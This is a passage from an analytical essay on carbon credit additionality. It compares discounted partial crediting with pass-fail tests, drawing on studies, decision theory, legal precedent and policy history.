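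Much of the other evidence measures something broader than additionality. Romm and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 65 studies that covered 972 million credits, almost a fifth of all those issued. At least 812 million probably represented no real reduction, so fewer than one in six were probably real. That ratio also reflects inflated baselines and other calculation errors, so it is not an estimate of q. If half of a group's credits go to additional projects, and each of these projects achieves a third of the reduction it claims, one credit in six is real. A reviewer who used one-sixth as the additional share and then corrected for the inflated claims would multiply by a third again, and count only one-eighteenth of the claimed reduction.

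### Separate factors for separate doubts

*The Carbon Credit Environmental Integrity (CENVI) Model* (Haase, Lauer and Schneider, 2025), from the Oeko-Institut, avoids this double counting by estimating each source of error separately. It divides credits into categories by project type, crediting programme and calculation method. One category contains all wind power credits that the Verified Carbon Standard issued under a particular CDM method. The model estimates four *integrity factors* for each category.

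| Integrity factor | Share of credits that represents | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantification | Reductions that are as large as claimed | The baseline is too high |
| Additionality | Reductions that needed the credits | A wind farm would have been profitable anyway |
| Permanence | Reductions that last 100 years, or that someone replaces if they do not | A forest burns down |
| Double issuance | Reductions that no other project has claimed | A cookstove project and a forest project claim the same trees |

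The total integrity factor is the product of four factors, which cover overestimation, additionality, permanence and double issuance. Haase and colleagues give the example of 100 wind power credits. The method overestimates a little, so 80 of the credits represent real reductions, and 20 of the same 100 come from additional projects. Permanence and double issuance are not a problem for wind power, so the total is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

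Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent. Suppose a category has 100 credits, of which 50 go to additional projects and 80 represent real reductions. Multiplying the two shares gives 40%. If all the overestimation occurs in projects that would have gone ahead anyway, all 50 credits from additional projects are sound, and the true share is 50%. If it all occurs in the additional projects, only 30 of their 50 credits are sound, and the true share is 30%. Haase and colleagues argue that the quality of a calculation method has nothing to do with whether a project needs credits. But they also note that projects with inflated claims receive more credits and are therefore more likely to become viable, which links the two.

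The additionality factor has two parts of its own, because a project may go ahead without credits either because it pays or because the law requires it:

additionality factor = (1 − V) × (1 − L × (1 − P)).

V is the share of credits from projects that would be viable without credits, or for which credits were not decisive. L is the share of reductions that the law requires anyway, such as the capture of methane from landfills in many developed countries. P is the share of those legally required reductions that the programme's rules exclude. In an example from Haase and colleagues, V is 20%, L is 60% and P is 85%. The rules cut the legally required share from 60% to 9%, so the factor is 0.8 × 0.91, or 73%.

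To set V, Haase and colleagues start from the type of project, which they consider the best predictor. For example, they look at how profitable wind farms usually are, including farms that haven't registered for credits. They then reduce V slightly if the programme requires evidence that developers had considered credits before investing. They ignore financial tests like the CDM's because these depend on assumptions, such as the cost of capital, that are hard to verify.

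They take their numbers from published studies where they can and otherwise rely on their own judgment. They aim for the best estimate, unlike the programmes that deduct for measurement uncertainty. If a study gives a range, they generally take the average. They acknowledge that quantitative research is scarce for some of the factors, that their judgments may be biased, and that an average for a category does not reflect the circumstances of each project. The lottery comparison suggests a further difficulty. If programmes tend to attract or select the more profitable projects of a type, a value of V for the whole type will be too low for the projects that receive credits.

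Because the values are so uncertain, Haase and colleagues publish only risk grades. A factor above 90% means low risk, from 66 to 90% medium, from 33 to 66% high, and below 33% very high. Hydropower's additionality risk is high to very high because governments often plan large dams for energy security or irrigation, and credits are unlikely to influence such plans. That risk, together with some overestimation of the reductions, puts 97% of hydropower's expected annual reductions in the worst overall grade.

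A category can also receive the worst grade when its additionality risk is only medium, as household biodigesters show. These turn manure into cooking gas, and they often need credit revenue because many families cannot afford to install them. But the usual methods greatly overestimate how much forest the gas saves, and some of the wood saved may burn or be cut later, so the biodigester categories assessed have a very high overall risk.

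CENVI informs buyers and regulators about credits but does not reduce the number that anyone receives. A reviewer would need the values behind the grades to set a discount with it. If a project claims 1,000 tonnes in a category graded very high risk, the grade alone fits any award from zero to 330 credits.

### Discounting by dependence on credit revenue

Newlin and Moffa propose a discount that a programme can calculate from each project's own finances. They object that once a renewable energy project passes the financial test, it earns credits for all its output, even if it makes most of its money from selling electricity. They call such projects *partially additional* and would credit only the part that credits finance:

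crediting rate = (required return − return without credits) ÷ required return.

They call the result a discount rate, although it is the share that the programme would credit.

Newlin and Moffa's example is the Nam Hinboun dam, a 15-megawatt hydropower plant in central Laos that began operating in 2022 and earns credits under the Verified Carbon Standard. According to its documents, the required return was 14.68%, based on the return on a US bond and the risk of investing in Laos. The expected return without credits was 9.92%. The dam therefore passed the financial test and qualified for 44,615 credits a year, one for every tonne it was expected to save. Under their formula, the crediting rate would be (14.68 − 9.92) ÷ 14.68, or 0.324, and the dam would receive 14,455 credits a year.

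The crediting rate depends on which measure is used. Newlin and Moffa also report that the dam has to bring in $5.61 million a year and earns $4.04 million without credits. Credits would have to supply the other $1.57 million, or 28% of the total, so the crediting rate would be 0.28 and the dam would receive about 12,500 credits. This differs from the rate based on returns because returns do not rise in proportion to revenue. One could also count only the part of each return above the yield on a safe bond, since nobody would build a dam in Laos for less than that yield. If the yield were 4%, the rate would be 4.76 ÷ 10.68, or about 0.45.

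A more serious problem is that none of these figures measures what the credits caused. Suppose investors require a 14.68% return, and 44,615 credits are just enough to reach it. Nobody would build the dam without the credits, so it is wholly additional and deserves full credit. At a rate of 0.324, the credits would close only about a third of the gap and raise the return to roughly 11.5%, so the dam would not be built and the whole emissions reduction would be lost. If investors would have accepted 9.92%, the credits caused nothing and the correct rate is zero. Applied to a group of such dams, a rate of 0.324 would be correct if about a third of them were additional, but the formula uses no information about other dams.

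Haase and colleagues hold that a reduction is either additional or not, with no degrees in between. A payment can still cause part of a project, as when a developer would otherwise have built a smaller wind farm. But the additional part then depends on how much the developer would have built without the payment, not on how much of the revenue comes from credits. Newlin and Moffa concede that some projects cannot be built in part, but argue that a programme should still distinguish between a project that gets 10% of its revenue from credits and one that gets 50%.

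Neither the financial test nor the formula addresses whether credit sales could have raised enough money to affect the decision to build. To bring in $1.57 million, the 44,615 credits would have to sell for about $35 each. Newlin and Moffa cite a minimum price of €8.10, before a premium, that Gold Standard, another private crediting programme, considers fair for renewable energy. At $10 a credit, the dam would earn about $446,000, less than a third of what it needed. Unless the investors expected much higher prices, they must have had other reasons to build or been content with a return below 14.68%. The dam may therefore have passed the test's comparison of returns even though credits made no difference to the decision.

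The formula can also be far too generous. Newlin and Moffa treat projects that prevent deforestation as completely additional, because leaving trees standing earns nothing without credits. But a landowner who never intended to fell the trees also gets all of the project's income from credits, and would receive full credit even though the project changed nothing. Romm and colleagues cite a review of avoided-deforestation projects in which only about one credit in 13 was real, and the formula would not discount these credits.

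The formula is at best a rough guide to the probability that a project needs credits. A large gap is better evidence of need than a small one, because a developer can easily understate a return by half a percentage point, but hiding five points is harder. If developers understate returns by three points on average, with a standard deviation of two points, a project with Nam Hinboun's gap of 4.76 points would have an 81% chance of truly falling short of the required return. A project with a forecast return of 14%, and so a gap of 0.68 points, would have a 12% chance. The formula ranks the two projects in the same order but credits them at 32% and 5%. To turn the gap into a probability, a reviewer would need to know how far developers' forecasts usually are from the truth, which the formula leaves out.

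Newlin and Moffa grant some merit to the objection that a project may need all of its credits to go ahead. They argue that this will be true less often than it might seem, because other revenue, politics and changes in the price of credits also influence whether developers build. They also expect the discount to raise prices by making credits scarcer and more trusted. Credits for removing carbon from the atmosphere already sell for nearly four times as much as those from renewable energy. If a project does fall through, they expect the money to go to another project or to buyers' own reductions, because the demand for credits remains.

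For Nam Hinboun, the price would have to triple before 14,455 credits earned as much as 44,615 did. Newlin and Moffa say estimating the effect on prices would take a full economic analysis, which they do not attempt. Their last reply assumes that buyers would pay for as many tonnes at the higher price and that the replacement project would be additional. If the replacement is another dam that investors would have built anyway, the discount has prevented a real reduction and the buyer has paid for no additional one.

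Newlin and Moffa give another reason for the discount, which does not depend on measuring what credits cause. Projects that also sell electricity can afford to sell their credits cheaply, and may drive out projects with no other income. Giving the electricity-selling projects fewer credits would reduce this advantage. But if that is the purpose, the crediting rate should depend on how far these projects can undercut the others, and it would not measure how many tonnes of emissions their credits had saved.

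## Partial credit compared with pass-fail judgments

A reviewer who thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being additional would refuse it under a pass-fail test with a 50% threshold, but credit 30% of it under a partial-credit rule. Which rule is better depends on how one counts the reviewer's mistakes and on how claimants react.

### Counting mistakes

Assume for now that claimants do not react, so the projects and claims stay the same whatever the reviewer decides. Each claim is for one tonne. With probability p the project is additional and the tonne is real. Otherwise the project changed nothing. A reviewer who credits an amount c is wrong by 1 − c if the project is additional and by c if it is not, so the expected error is

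p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c.

If p is below 0.5, the expected error grows with c, so the reviewer should give no credit. If p is above 0.5, the error shrinks as c grows, so the reviewer should give full credit. Partial credit never has a lower expected error than this threshold rule. For a claim with p = 0.3, giving no credit has an expected error of 0.30 tonnes, while a credit of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42 tonnes.

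The ranking reverses if we square the errors, which makes one error of a whole tonne ten times as bad as ten errors of a tenth of a tonne. The expected squared error, p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², is smallest when c = p. At p = 0.3, it is 0.21 for partial credit and 0.30 for refusal.

| Probability of being additional | Expected error, threshold | Expected error, partial credit | Squared error, threshold | Squared error, partial credit |
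|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Partial credit helps most when the evidence is evenly balanced. At a probability of 0.5, it halves the squared error of a pass-fail judgment and leaves the absolute error unchanged. At 0.1, it reduces the squared error only slightly and nearly doubles the absolute error.

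Partial credit also gets the total right on average, as with the 100 projects like Southern. For 100 claims with p = 0.3, it gives 30 credits for about 30 tonnes of real reductions, while the threshold gives none. But the errors on individual claims add up to 42 tonnes under partial credit and only 30 under the threshold. The threshold could also get the total right if there were another 100 claims with p = 0.7, since it would then give 100 credits for about 100 tonnes across all 200 claims, but a reviewer cannot count on such a balance.

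For the climate, only the total credit matters, because too much for one project makes up for too little for another. But that doesn't help a developer who needed a full credit and received 0.3. And a reviewer assessing a single claim has no other claims to offset an error.

The threshold also works with rough estimates. A reviewer who estimates p at 0.3 when it is really 0.1 still correctly rejects the claim under the threshold, but would give three times the correct amount under partial credit.

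### The same choice in court

Civil courts face a similar problem when a defendant may or may not have caused an injury. They usually require the claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused it. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Claimants receive full damages if they meet it and nothing if they don't.

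The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in 1987 in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*. A 13-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he developed a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that this would have happened even with prompt treatment, so he awarded the boy £11,500 for the disability, a quarter of the full £46,000. The House of Lords overturned this award because the fall alone had probably been enough to cause the disability, so in law the delay had not caused it.

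If the hospital treated 100 such patients in the same way, its delays would disable about 25 of them and cause £1.15 million of harm. Under the House of Lords' rule, it would pay nothing. Under the trial judge's rule, it would pay exactly £1.15 million, but 75 patients would receive £11,500 each for a disability the hospital had not caused, and the other 25 would receive only a quarter of what they had lost. Supporters of the trial judge's approach respond with the *loss of chance* argument, which holds that every patient lost a one-in-four chance of recovery and that £11,500 is full compensation for that chance.

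Kaye, in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, notes that several commentators and at least one court have favoured discounted damages in some situations. He compares the rules using statistical decision theory, which judges a rule by the expected loss from its errors, as in the calculations above. Orloff and Stedinger (1983) also examine the preponderance standard in *Framework for Evaluating the Preponderance-Of-The-Evidence Standard*, and Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, challenges the usual description of that standard as a fixed probability threshold of 0.5.

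The threshold need not be 50%. If giving a tonne too much credit is three times as bad as giving a tonne too little, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) from full credit and p from refusal, so the reviewer should give full credit only when p exceeds 0.75. Unequal losses therefore justify moving the threshold but do not by themselves justify partial credit.

A court's award can make hospitals more careful in future, but it cannot change whether the delay caused this boy's disability. A carbon programme, by contrast, announces its rule before developers decide what to report and whether to build, so the rule can influence both decisions.

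### Cliffs at the threshold

Near a threshold, a small change in the evidence has a large effect on the award, which economists call a *cliff effect*. If a developer can raise the reviewer's estimate of p from 0.49 to 0.51, the threshold rule gives one more credit per tonne, while partial credit gives 0.02 more. In the preprint *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets*, Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues (2025) argue that strict thresholds probably distort incentives in this way, and they propose replacing the CDM's kind of test with partial credit.

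In the CDM, the pass-fail threshold is the benchmark return, so a developer whose forecast is just above it gains a great deal by slightly understating the forecast. Some developers could also choose the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues found only two benchmarks among 1,614 Chinese wind projects, nearly all of which used 8%, but 335 among 1,107 Indian wind projects. An Indian developer who expected a 12% return might therefore have argued for a 13% benchmark without misstating the project's return.

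Ruan and colleagues propose that regulators draw up *positive lists* of eligible project types in each country and give every project on a list the same crediting rate. A developer would then have nothing to gain from understating a project's return. But the industry as a whole would have a great deal to gain from a higher rate, and credit would still drop abruptly, say from half to nothing, for projects just outside the list.

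### When developers can walk away

Developers can also respond to a discount by not building. Suppose 200 projects could each save one tonne. Of these, 100 would happen anyway, and the other 100 need extra money, in amounts spread evenly from zero to the price of a full credit.

With full credit, all 200 projects go ahead and receive 200 credits, but only 100 tonnes of the reductions are additional. The excess is 100 credits. At a crediting rate of c, a project that needs money goes ahead only if c times the credit price covers its need, so 100c of these projects do. They receive 100c² credits between them. The projects that would have happened anyway receive 100c. The excess is therefore

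100c + 100c² − 100c = 100c².

| Crediting rate | Additional projects that go ahead | Credits issued | Excess credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 131 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 31 | 6 |

Halving the credit cuts the excess from 100 to 25, but it also cuts the real reductions from 100 tonnes to 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the credits are for. If buyers use every credit to justify a tonne of their own emissions, the programme raises total emissions by the excess, so half credit is better than full credit, and no programme is better still. If the payment is an ordinary subsidy that doesn't permit anyone to pollute, each real tonne costs less under half credit (1.5 credits instead of 2), but the programme achieves only half as much. The second case is common because, as *The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach,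 2024) points out, governments face the additionality problem whenever they subsidise an activity.

The example also shows why it can be hard to set the crediting rate equal to the share of projects that are additional. With full credit, half the projects are additional, so the programme might lower the rate to one-half. But then 50 of the additional projects drop out, and only 50 of the remaining 150 are additional, so the programme would have to lower the rate to one-third to match. At one-third, only a quarter are additional. If the programme keeps lowering the rate to match the share, the rate will approach zero.

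This happens because some additional projects need almost the full price of a credit. If none needed more than half the price, a rate of 0.5 would lose no additional projects, and the programme would issue 100 credits for 100 tonnes of real reductions. A reviewer who wants to discount therefore has to know how many projects are additional and how much revenue they can lose and still go ahead.

If a pass-fail test passes a fraction t of the additional projects and f of the others, it does better than a discount with the same real reductions when f is less than t². Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of the additional projects and 40% of the others, and gives full credit to each. The programme then achieves 80 tonnes of real reductions with an excess of 40 credits. A discount would need a rate of 0.8 to achieve the same reductions, and would leave an excess of 64. Even a mediocre test can meet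 this condition, but a test that passes 90% of both groups fails it, with an excess of 90 against 81 for the discount, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

A programme can also combine partial credit with a pass-fail test. If 80 additional and 40 non-additional projects pass and are offered half credit, only 40 of the additional projects go ahead, and they receive 20 credits. The 40 non-additional projects receive another 20. The programme therefore issues 40 credits for 40 tonnes of real reductions, leaving no excess. Without the test, a discount could remove the excess only by cutting all credit to zero.

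All these figures assume that earning credits does not lead a project that would have happened anyway to cut emissions further. Globus-Harris and Karney (2026), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, dispute this. When the price of credits rises, the owner of a wind farm that would have been built anyway has a reason to produce more electricity, for example by shortening maintenance stoppages. In their economic model, the output of additional and non-additional suppliers grows by the same percentage if their costs are alike. A discount affects a supplier much as a lower price does, so it would also reduce this extra output.

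Their model also includes effects that make credits worth less. Subsidised renewable energy changes prices and production throughout the economy, and for many plausible parameter values total emissions fall by less than the conventional calculation implies. In extreme cases emissions rise, even though the credited projects are additional. A crediting rate based only on the additional share leaves out both kinds of effect.

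### A simulation with Chinese wind farms

Ruan and colleagues created 10,000 imaginary wind farms of 50 MW each to test partial credit on more realistic projects, using the CDM's records of Chinese wind projects. Developers of the real projects had reported an average return of 6.2% without credits, below the 8% benchmark. Credits at $12.50 a tonne were expected to add 2.8 percentage points. The CDM approved 94% of the applications.

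Ruan and colleagues assume that half of the farms would have been profitable anyway, drawing on evidence about Indian wind farms. For this to be true, the average return must have been 8%, about 1.8 percentage points higher than developers reported.

They then compare two systems. In the pass-fail system, a regulator makes mistakes but is less likely to approve farms with higher true returns. In the main scenario, a lenient regulator believes that 90% of the farms are additional and in effect uses a benchmark of 8.73%. In the partial-credit system, every farm that applies receives half its credits without a test.

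The results below are annual emissions reductions per farm, averaged over the whole pool. Ruan and colleagues report the differences, and the levels follow from their other figures.

| Regulator in the pass-fail system | Pass-fail (tonnes) | Half credit (tonnes) | Gain from half credit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, approves 90% | 2,700 | 25,900 | 23,171 |
| Lenient | 15,900 | 25,900 | 9,959 |
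| Unbiased but imprecise | 23,500 | 25,900 | 2,379 |
| Near-perfect | 46,400 | 25,900 | −20,470 |

Half credit beats every regulator except the near-perfect one. But it beats the unbiased, imprecise regulator by only about a tenth, so much of its advantage in the main scenario arises because the regulator there is lenient.

The preprint's summary goes further, saying that pass-fail outperforms partial credit only if the regulator is accurate and unbiased, and the crediting rate is far from the true additional share. The near-perfect scenario contradicts this, since the crediting rate and the additional share are both 0.5 and pass-fail still achieves 20,470 tonnes more.

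These results seem to subtract only the credits that went to non-additional farms. If buyers use the other credits to justify emissions, those should be subtracted too. The near-perfect regulator then loses its lead over half credit, because both issue about one credit for each tonne of real reductions and have a net effect close to zero. The lenient regulator does much worse than either because it issues far more credits than there are real reductions.

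The financial results are less reliable. Ruan and colleagues report that half credit reduces emissions by 53,290 tonnes per million dollars of credits, compared with 16,395 tonnes under the lenient regulator. But their figures imply that the value of the half credits varies with the regulator, from about $311,000 to $545,000 per farm. It should be the same in every scenario, because half credit doesn't depend on the regulator's test. In each scenario the value is exactly half of the pass-fail figure, which suggests a calculation error. Full credit for every farm would be worth about $1.2 million, so half credit should be worth about $600,000 and achieve about 43,000 tonnes per million dollars. That is still far better than the lenient regulator, but worse than the near-perfect regulator's 73,992 tonnes, which Ruan and colleagues rank below half credit on this measure.

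### Why half credit did so well

Half credit lost half of the additional projects in the example with 200 projects, but almost none in the simulation. Full credits add 2.8 percentage points to a farm's return on average, so half credits add about 1.4, and only farms with a true return below 6.6% would still miss the 8% benchmark. The simulated returns have a standard deviation of only 0.57 points around 8%, so fewer than one farm in 100 is below 6.6%.

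This depends on both the price of credits and how similar the farms are. If credits sold for $5 instead of $12.50, half credits would add only about 0.56 points, and about 16 farms in 100 would drop out, a third of the additional ones. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, about 18 in 100 would drop out even at the original price. Ruan and colleagues found that partial credit performs worse as the spread of returns increases, and that it does worse than the lenient regulator once the spread reaches about 1.5 points. They conclude that regulators should apply a common rate only to groups of similar projects.

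The two systems also start from different information. The lenient regulator believes that 90% of the farms are additional, while whoever sets the crediting rate knows that the true figure is 50%. The following estimates assume that all farms are equally large and that the reported shares of additional farms are shares of the whole pool, the reading that fits the emissions results. Of every 100 farms, the lenient regulator credits about 47 additional and 33 non-additional ones, for a net reduction equal to 14 farms' output. Half credit achieves a net reduction of about 24. But if whoever sets the rate also believed the 90% figure and set the rate at 0.9, the 50 additional farms would go ahead and the other 50 would receive credits worth 45 farms' output, for a net reduction of only 5. On these figures, partial credit beats the lenient regulator only if the rate is below about 0.7.

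Ruan and colleagues suggest that programmes could set higher crediting rates where regulators have approved more applications, as with solar power in Thailand or cookstoves in Bangladesh. But rates based on past approvals would carry over the old regulators' leniency. The paper's main scenario assumes that the CDM approved 94% of Chinese wind projects when only half were additional. Approval rates also vary with the regulator. The CDM registered 26% of Brazilian biomass projects, while the voluntary programmes registered 90%.

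Setting the rate below the additional share does less harm than setting it above. Ruan and colleagues found that the best rate was around 0.4, a little below the additional share. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts every non-additional farm's credits by a fifth, while few additional farms drop out. A low rate also gives some protection if the programme overstates each project's reductions. When Ruan and colleagues added such errors to the simulation, the net reduction fell to zero once about 35% of credits were unreal under the lenient regulator, compared with about 50% under half credit.

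Another assumption is that dropping the test would not bring in new applicants. The simulated pool is based on projects that applied to the CDM, but a positive list would offer credits to any eligible farm, including those whose owners had never thought applying was worthwhile. In the study of Indian wind farms, only about a third had registered, and fewer than half of those were additional. If a positive list had credited all the farms, at most about one in six would have been additional, and a rate of 0.5 would have been far too high. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out projects that never applied.

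They also acknowledge that real developers exaggerate by different amounts, whereas the simulation assumes they all exaggerate equally. This assumption could favour a pass-fail test. If every developer understates the return by 1.8 points, a regulator who knows this can add 1.8 points to each report and judge every farm correctly. The simulated regulator still makes errors. Real developers' reports would be harder to correct, and an honest developer could lose out to a dishonest one. A common crediting rate avoids that problem because it does not depend on the reports.

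### Which countries lose

Discounts can also shift projects from one country to another. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs $6 in China and $10 in Malawi, buyers will prefer Chinese credits. But if the programme credits Chinese projects at a rate of 0.5, a Chinese developer has to cut two tonnes to earn one credit. Each Chinese credit then costs $12, and Malawi's credits are cheaper.

Castro and Michaelowa (2010) studied discounts on emission credits in *The impact of discounting emission credits on the competitiveness of different CDM host countries*. Advocates hoped discounts would make up for non-additional projects, help poorer countries compete, and encourage more advanced developing countries to leave the CDM and commit to their own reductions. The rates in the study depended on each country's income and emissions per person. One scheme discounted credits only from the most advanced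 host countries, and the other also discounted credits from China.

Castro and Michaelowa estimated costs from the documents of 108 projects in 16 countries to work out how many tonnes China, India, other advanced Asian countries and the least developed countries could offer at each price. The discounts made credits from the affected countries more expensive, as intended. But the least developed countries gained little because they had few projects to offer, even when Castro and Michaelowa added the potential that a World Bank study had found in sub-Saharan Africa. Developers there faced financial, technical and institutional barriers that a discount on Chinese credits would not remove.

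## The charge that discounts are arbitrary

The last two sections mostly tied the crediting rate to an estimate of the additional share. Legislators and negotiators have often based their proposed rates on something else, which makes discounts easy to dismiss as arbitrary.

### Where the numbers came from

A *haircut* is a fixed percentage cut that a rule applies to a whole class of claims, regardless of the evidence for each one. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, contained one. The bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies use offsets in place of some of their emission permits, called allowances. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate, as Newlin and Moffa note.

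According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 3*, the bill's first draft required 1.25 tonnes of reductions for each one-tonne allowance, which is a crediting rate of 0.8. The version introduced in Congress dropped this discount for all domestic offsets, and for international offsets from 2012 to 2017. That makes little sense as a measure of doubt about offsets, because it would mean that a foreign project deserved full credit in 2017 and 20% less in 2018.

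Cost is a likelier explanation. The bill allowed companies to buy over a billion tonnes of international offsets a year, and Fawcett, in a paper for the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), describes these offsets as central to containing the bill's cost. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, said during the negotiations that such a bill was unlikely to pass unless it kept permit prices down. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that dropping the haircut would increase the use of domestic offsets by 11%.

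The haircut's effect would have depended on how many of the credits represented real reductions. Companies would have needed 1.25 billion credits to cover a billion tonnes of their own emissions. If every credit represented a real reduction, global emissions would have fallen by 250 million tonnes. If 80% did, emissions would have stayed the same, and if only half did, they would have risen by 375 million tonnes. Lazarus, Erickson and Schneider (2013), in *Potential for International Offsets to Provide a Net Decrease of GHG Emissions*, hold that a net decrease depends on fairly certain additionality as well as on measures such as discounts.

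The US Clean Air Act uses similar ratios. A company that wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area with unhealthy air must obtain reductions elsewhere that exceed its own emissions. For the pollutants that form ozone, the required ratio rises with the severity of the area's problem, from 1.1:1 in the mildest category to 1.5:1 in the worst. These ratios reflect how much the air has to improve, since a reduction is just as real in a smoggy city as in a cleaner one. *Certified Emission Reductions Weights for Improved CDM Projects* (Francois and Hamaide, 2010) cites the Act as a successful precedent that encouraged power plants to cut their own emissions instead of buying offsets.

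Wetland ratios have a different purpose. Salzman and Weisbach explain that a US developer who fills 10 acres of wetland may have to buy credits for 20 or 30 acres of newly created wetland, because some of it may later fail. A ratio of 2 to 1 makes up for the loss if half the new wetland fails, and a ratio of 3 to 1 does so if two-thirds fails.

Francois and Hamaide also review proposals for the CDM. Chung (2007) and Lambert Schneider (2009) mainly wanted discounts to make the CDM reduce global emissions instead of only moving reductions from one country to another. Chung saw this as a way for developing countries to contribute without accepting binding targets. If governments wanted a tenth of all CDM reductions to benefit the atmosphere, the crediting rate would be 0.9 even if every project were certain to be additional. The idea of using a discount to make up for non-additional projects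 came from Greenpeace in 2000.

### One discount, several purposes

Kollmuss, Lazarus and Smith (2010), in *Discounting offsets*, list several purposes for discounts, including strengthening environmental integrity and favouring certain project types or regions. They point out that, whatever the approach, it is hard to find a rate that is politically acceptable, maximises the benefits and minimises the harm. They call discounting "no silver bullet" but think policymakers should consider it for specific objectives.

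The evidence that would justify a number depends on its purpose.

| Purpose of the discount | What would justify its size |
|---|---|
| Make up for non-additional projects | An estimate of the additional share |
| Allow for measurement error | A confidence interval and a tolerated risk |
| Insure against later failure | The failure rate of similar projects |
| Reduce global emissions | A target that governments have agreed |
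| Favour poorer countries | A judgment about fairness, and evidence of how investors will respond |

Francois and Hamaide propose the reverse of a discount for projects in the least developed countries, which would earn more than one credit per tonne, with a discount on projects in Brazil, India and China to balance the total. Those three countries accounted for 78% of expected CDM credits. If the least developed countries supplied 1%, doubling their credits would require a discount of only 1.3% on those three countries. The double credit would not mean that a project in Malawi had saved twice as much as its meters showed.

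Vrolijk and Phillips (2013), in *Net Mitigation through the CDM*, a report for the Swedish Energy Agency, argue that doubts about additionality should be addressed with better tests, not with a discount meant to reduce global emissions. A discount that serves both purposes is hard to check. A crediting rate of 0.72, for example, could combine a factor of 0.9 for additionality with one of 0.8 for reducing global emissions, or the other way round. If new evidence showed that every project was additional, the rate should rise to 0.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

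*Options for utilizing the CDM for global emission reductions* (Butzengeiger-Geyer, Castro and colleagues, 2010), a study for the German Environment Agency, concludes that discounting was technically feasible but politically "a massive challenge". In the UN negotiations, the EU and South Korea supported it, while Australia and the Alliance of Small Island States opposed it. The study lists the "use of symbolic numbers" among the indicators of whether governments could agree on a reform. A figure such as 50% may therefore win support for reasons unrelated to evidence.

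Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues are also unsure whether discounts would reduce the number of non-additional projects. A discount makes credits scarcer and so raises their price. If a 20% discount raised the price by 30%, a project would earn 4% more than before, and more non-additional projects might apply. In their economic model, discounts and other CDM reforms increased total emissions reductions, but only modestly.

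### The EU's plans for international credits

The European Union must now decide how to treat international credits under its 2040 climate target. In December 2025, EU negotiators reached a political agreement to cut net emissions by 90% from their 1990 level (Pfluger 2025, *International (Article 6) Credits under the EU 2040 Climate Target*). Credits may supply up to 5% at EU level, and member states might be able to use another 5% towards their national objectives (Florence School of Regulation, *International credits will be used in the European climate target*). If credits replaced five percentage points of domestic cuts, the EU's own emissions in 2040 would be 15% of the 1990 level instead of 10%.

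In early 2026, the European Commission asked for evidence to help it assess the rules for these credits. *Legal framework for the possible use of international credits* (2026), a response from the environmental group Carbon Market Watch, opposes relying on credits at all. It also asks that host countries receive at least half of the mitigation benefits, and that more than the current minimum of 2% go towards an overall reduction in global emissions, though it does not ask for a discount by name.

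Both demands would act as discounts on the tonnes a European buyer could count. If a project saved 100 tonnes and the host country kept 50, the EU could count only the other 50. But the atmosphere might not gain anything, because the host could use its share towards its own target, whereas nobody could use the tonnes set aside for the overall reduction.

Giving the host a 50% share is a judgment about fairness, and the evidence that Carbon Market Watch cites would justify very different discounts. In the analysis of 972 million credits described earlier, real reductions made up 11% of credits from cookstoves, 25% from avoided deforestation and 68% from destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas. A rate of 0.5 would be far too generous for cookstoves and too harsh for HFC-23 if it were used to correct for unreal credits.

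### The argument against any number

These examples show that people have chosen discounts for mixed or unstated reasons. The charge of arbitrariness goes further and holds that no additionality discount could be justified. It rests on three premises:

1. A discount needs a number.
2. Only knowledge of the counterfactual could justify that number.
3. Knowledge of the counterfactual is exactly what the reviewer lacks.

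If all three are true, any number the reviewer picks is unjustified. Each is open to challenge.

### What a reviewer can know about a group

Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 60 recover, while 40 recover in a similar group of 100 who take a placebo. The drug seems to have caused about 20 of the 60 recoveries. Nobody can say which 20, since no patient took both the drug and the placebo, but a doctor who attributed one-third of the recoveries to the drug would have evidence for that figure.

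The same reasoning applies to carbon projects. Carbon Market Watch cites a 2026 paper by Rana and colleagues, who argue that nobody can reliably prove that a reduction is due to any single project. Even if they are right, comparing many projects with similar sites that received no credits can still reveal the average effect. Setting a discount for a group therefore does not require the knowledge of single cases that is missing in the third premise.

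Evidence about carbon projects is weaker than evidence from a drug trial, though, because developers choose whether to apply. It can also take years to arrive. Vrolijk and Phillips quote a high-level panel on the CDM that in 2012 found no conclusive evidence that a large number of projects were non-additional. In 2016, the European Commission's study rated 85% of the projects it covered as unlikely to deliver sound reductions. A reviewer who relied on the panel might have set almost no discount in 2012 and would then have had to reconsider.

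### Defending a range

A reviewer who doesn't know the counterfactual and can't justify a single discount rate may still be able to justify a range that excludes most possible rates. The premise that only knowledge of the counterfactual could justify a number is therefore also too strong.

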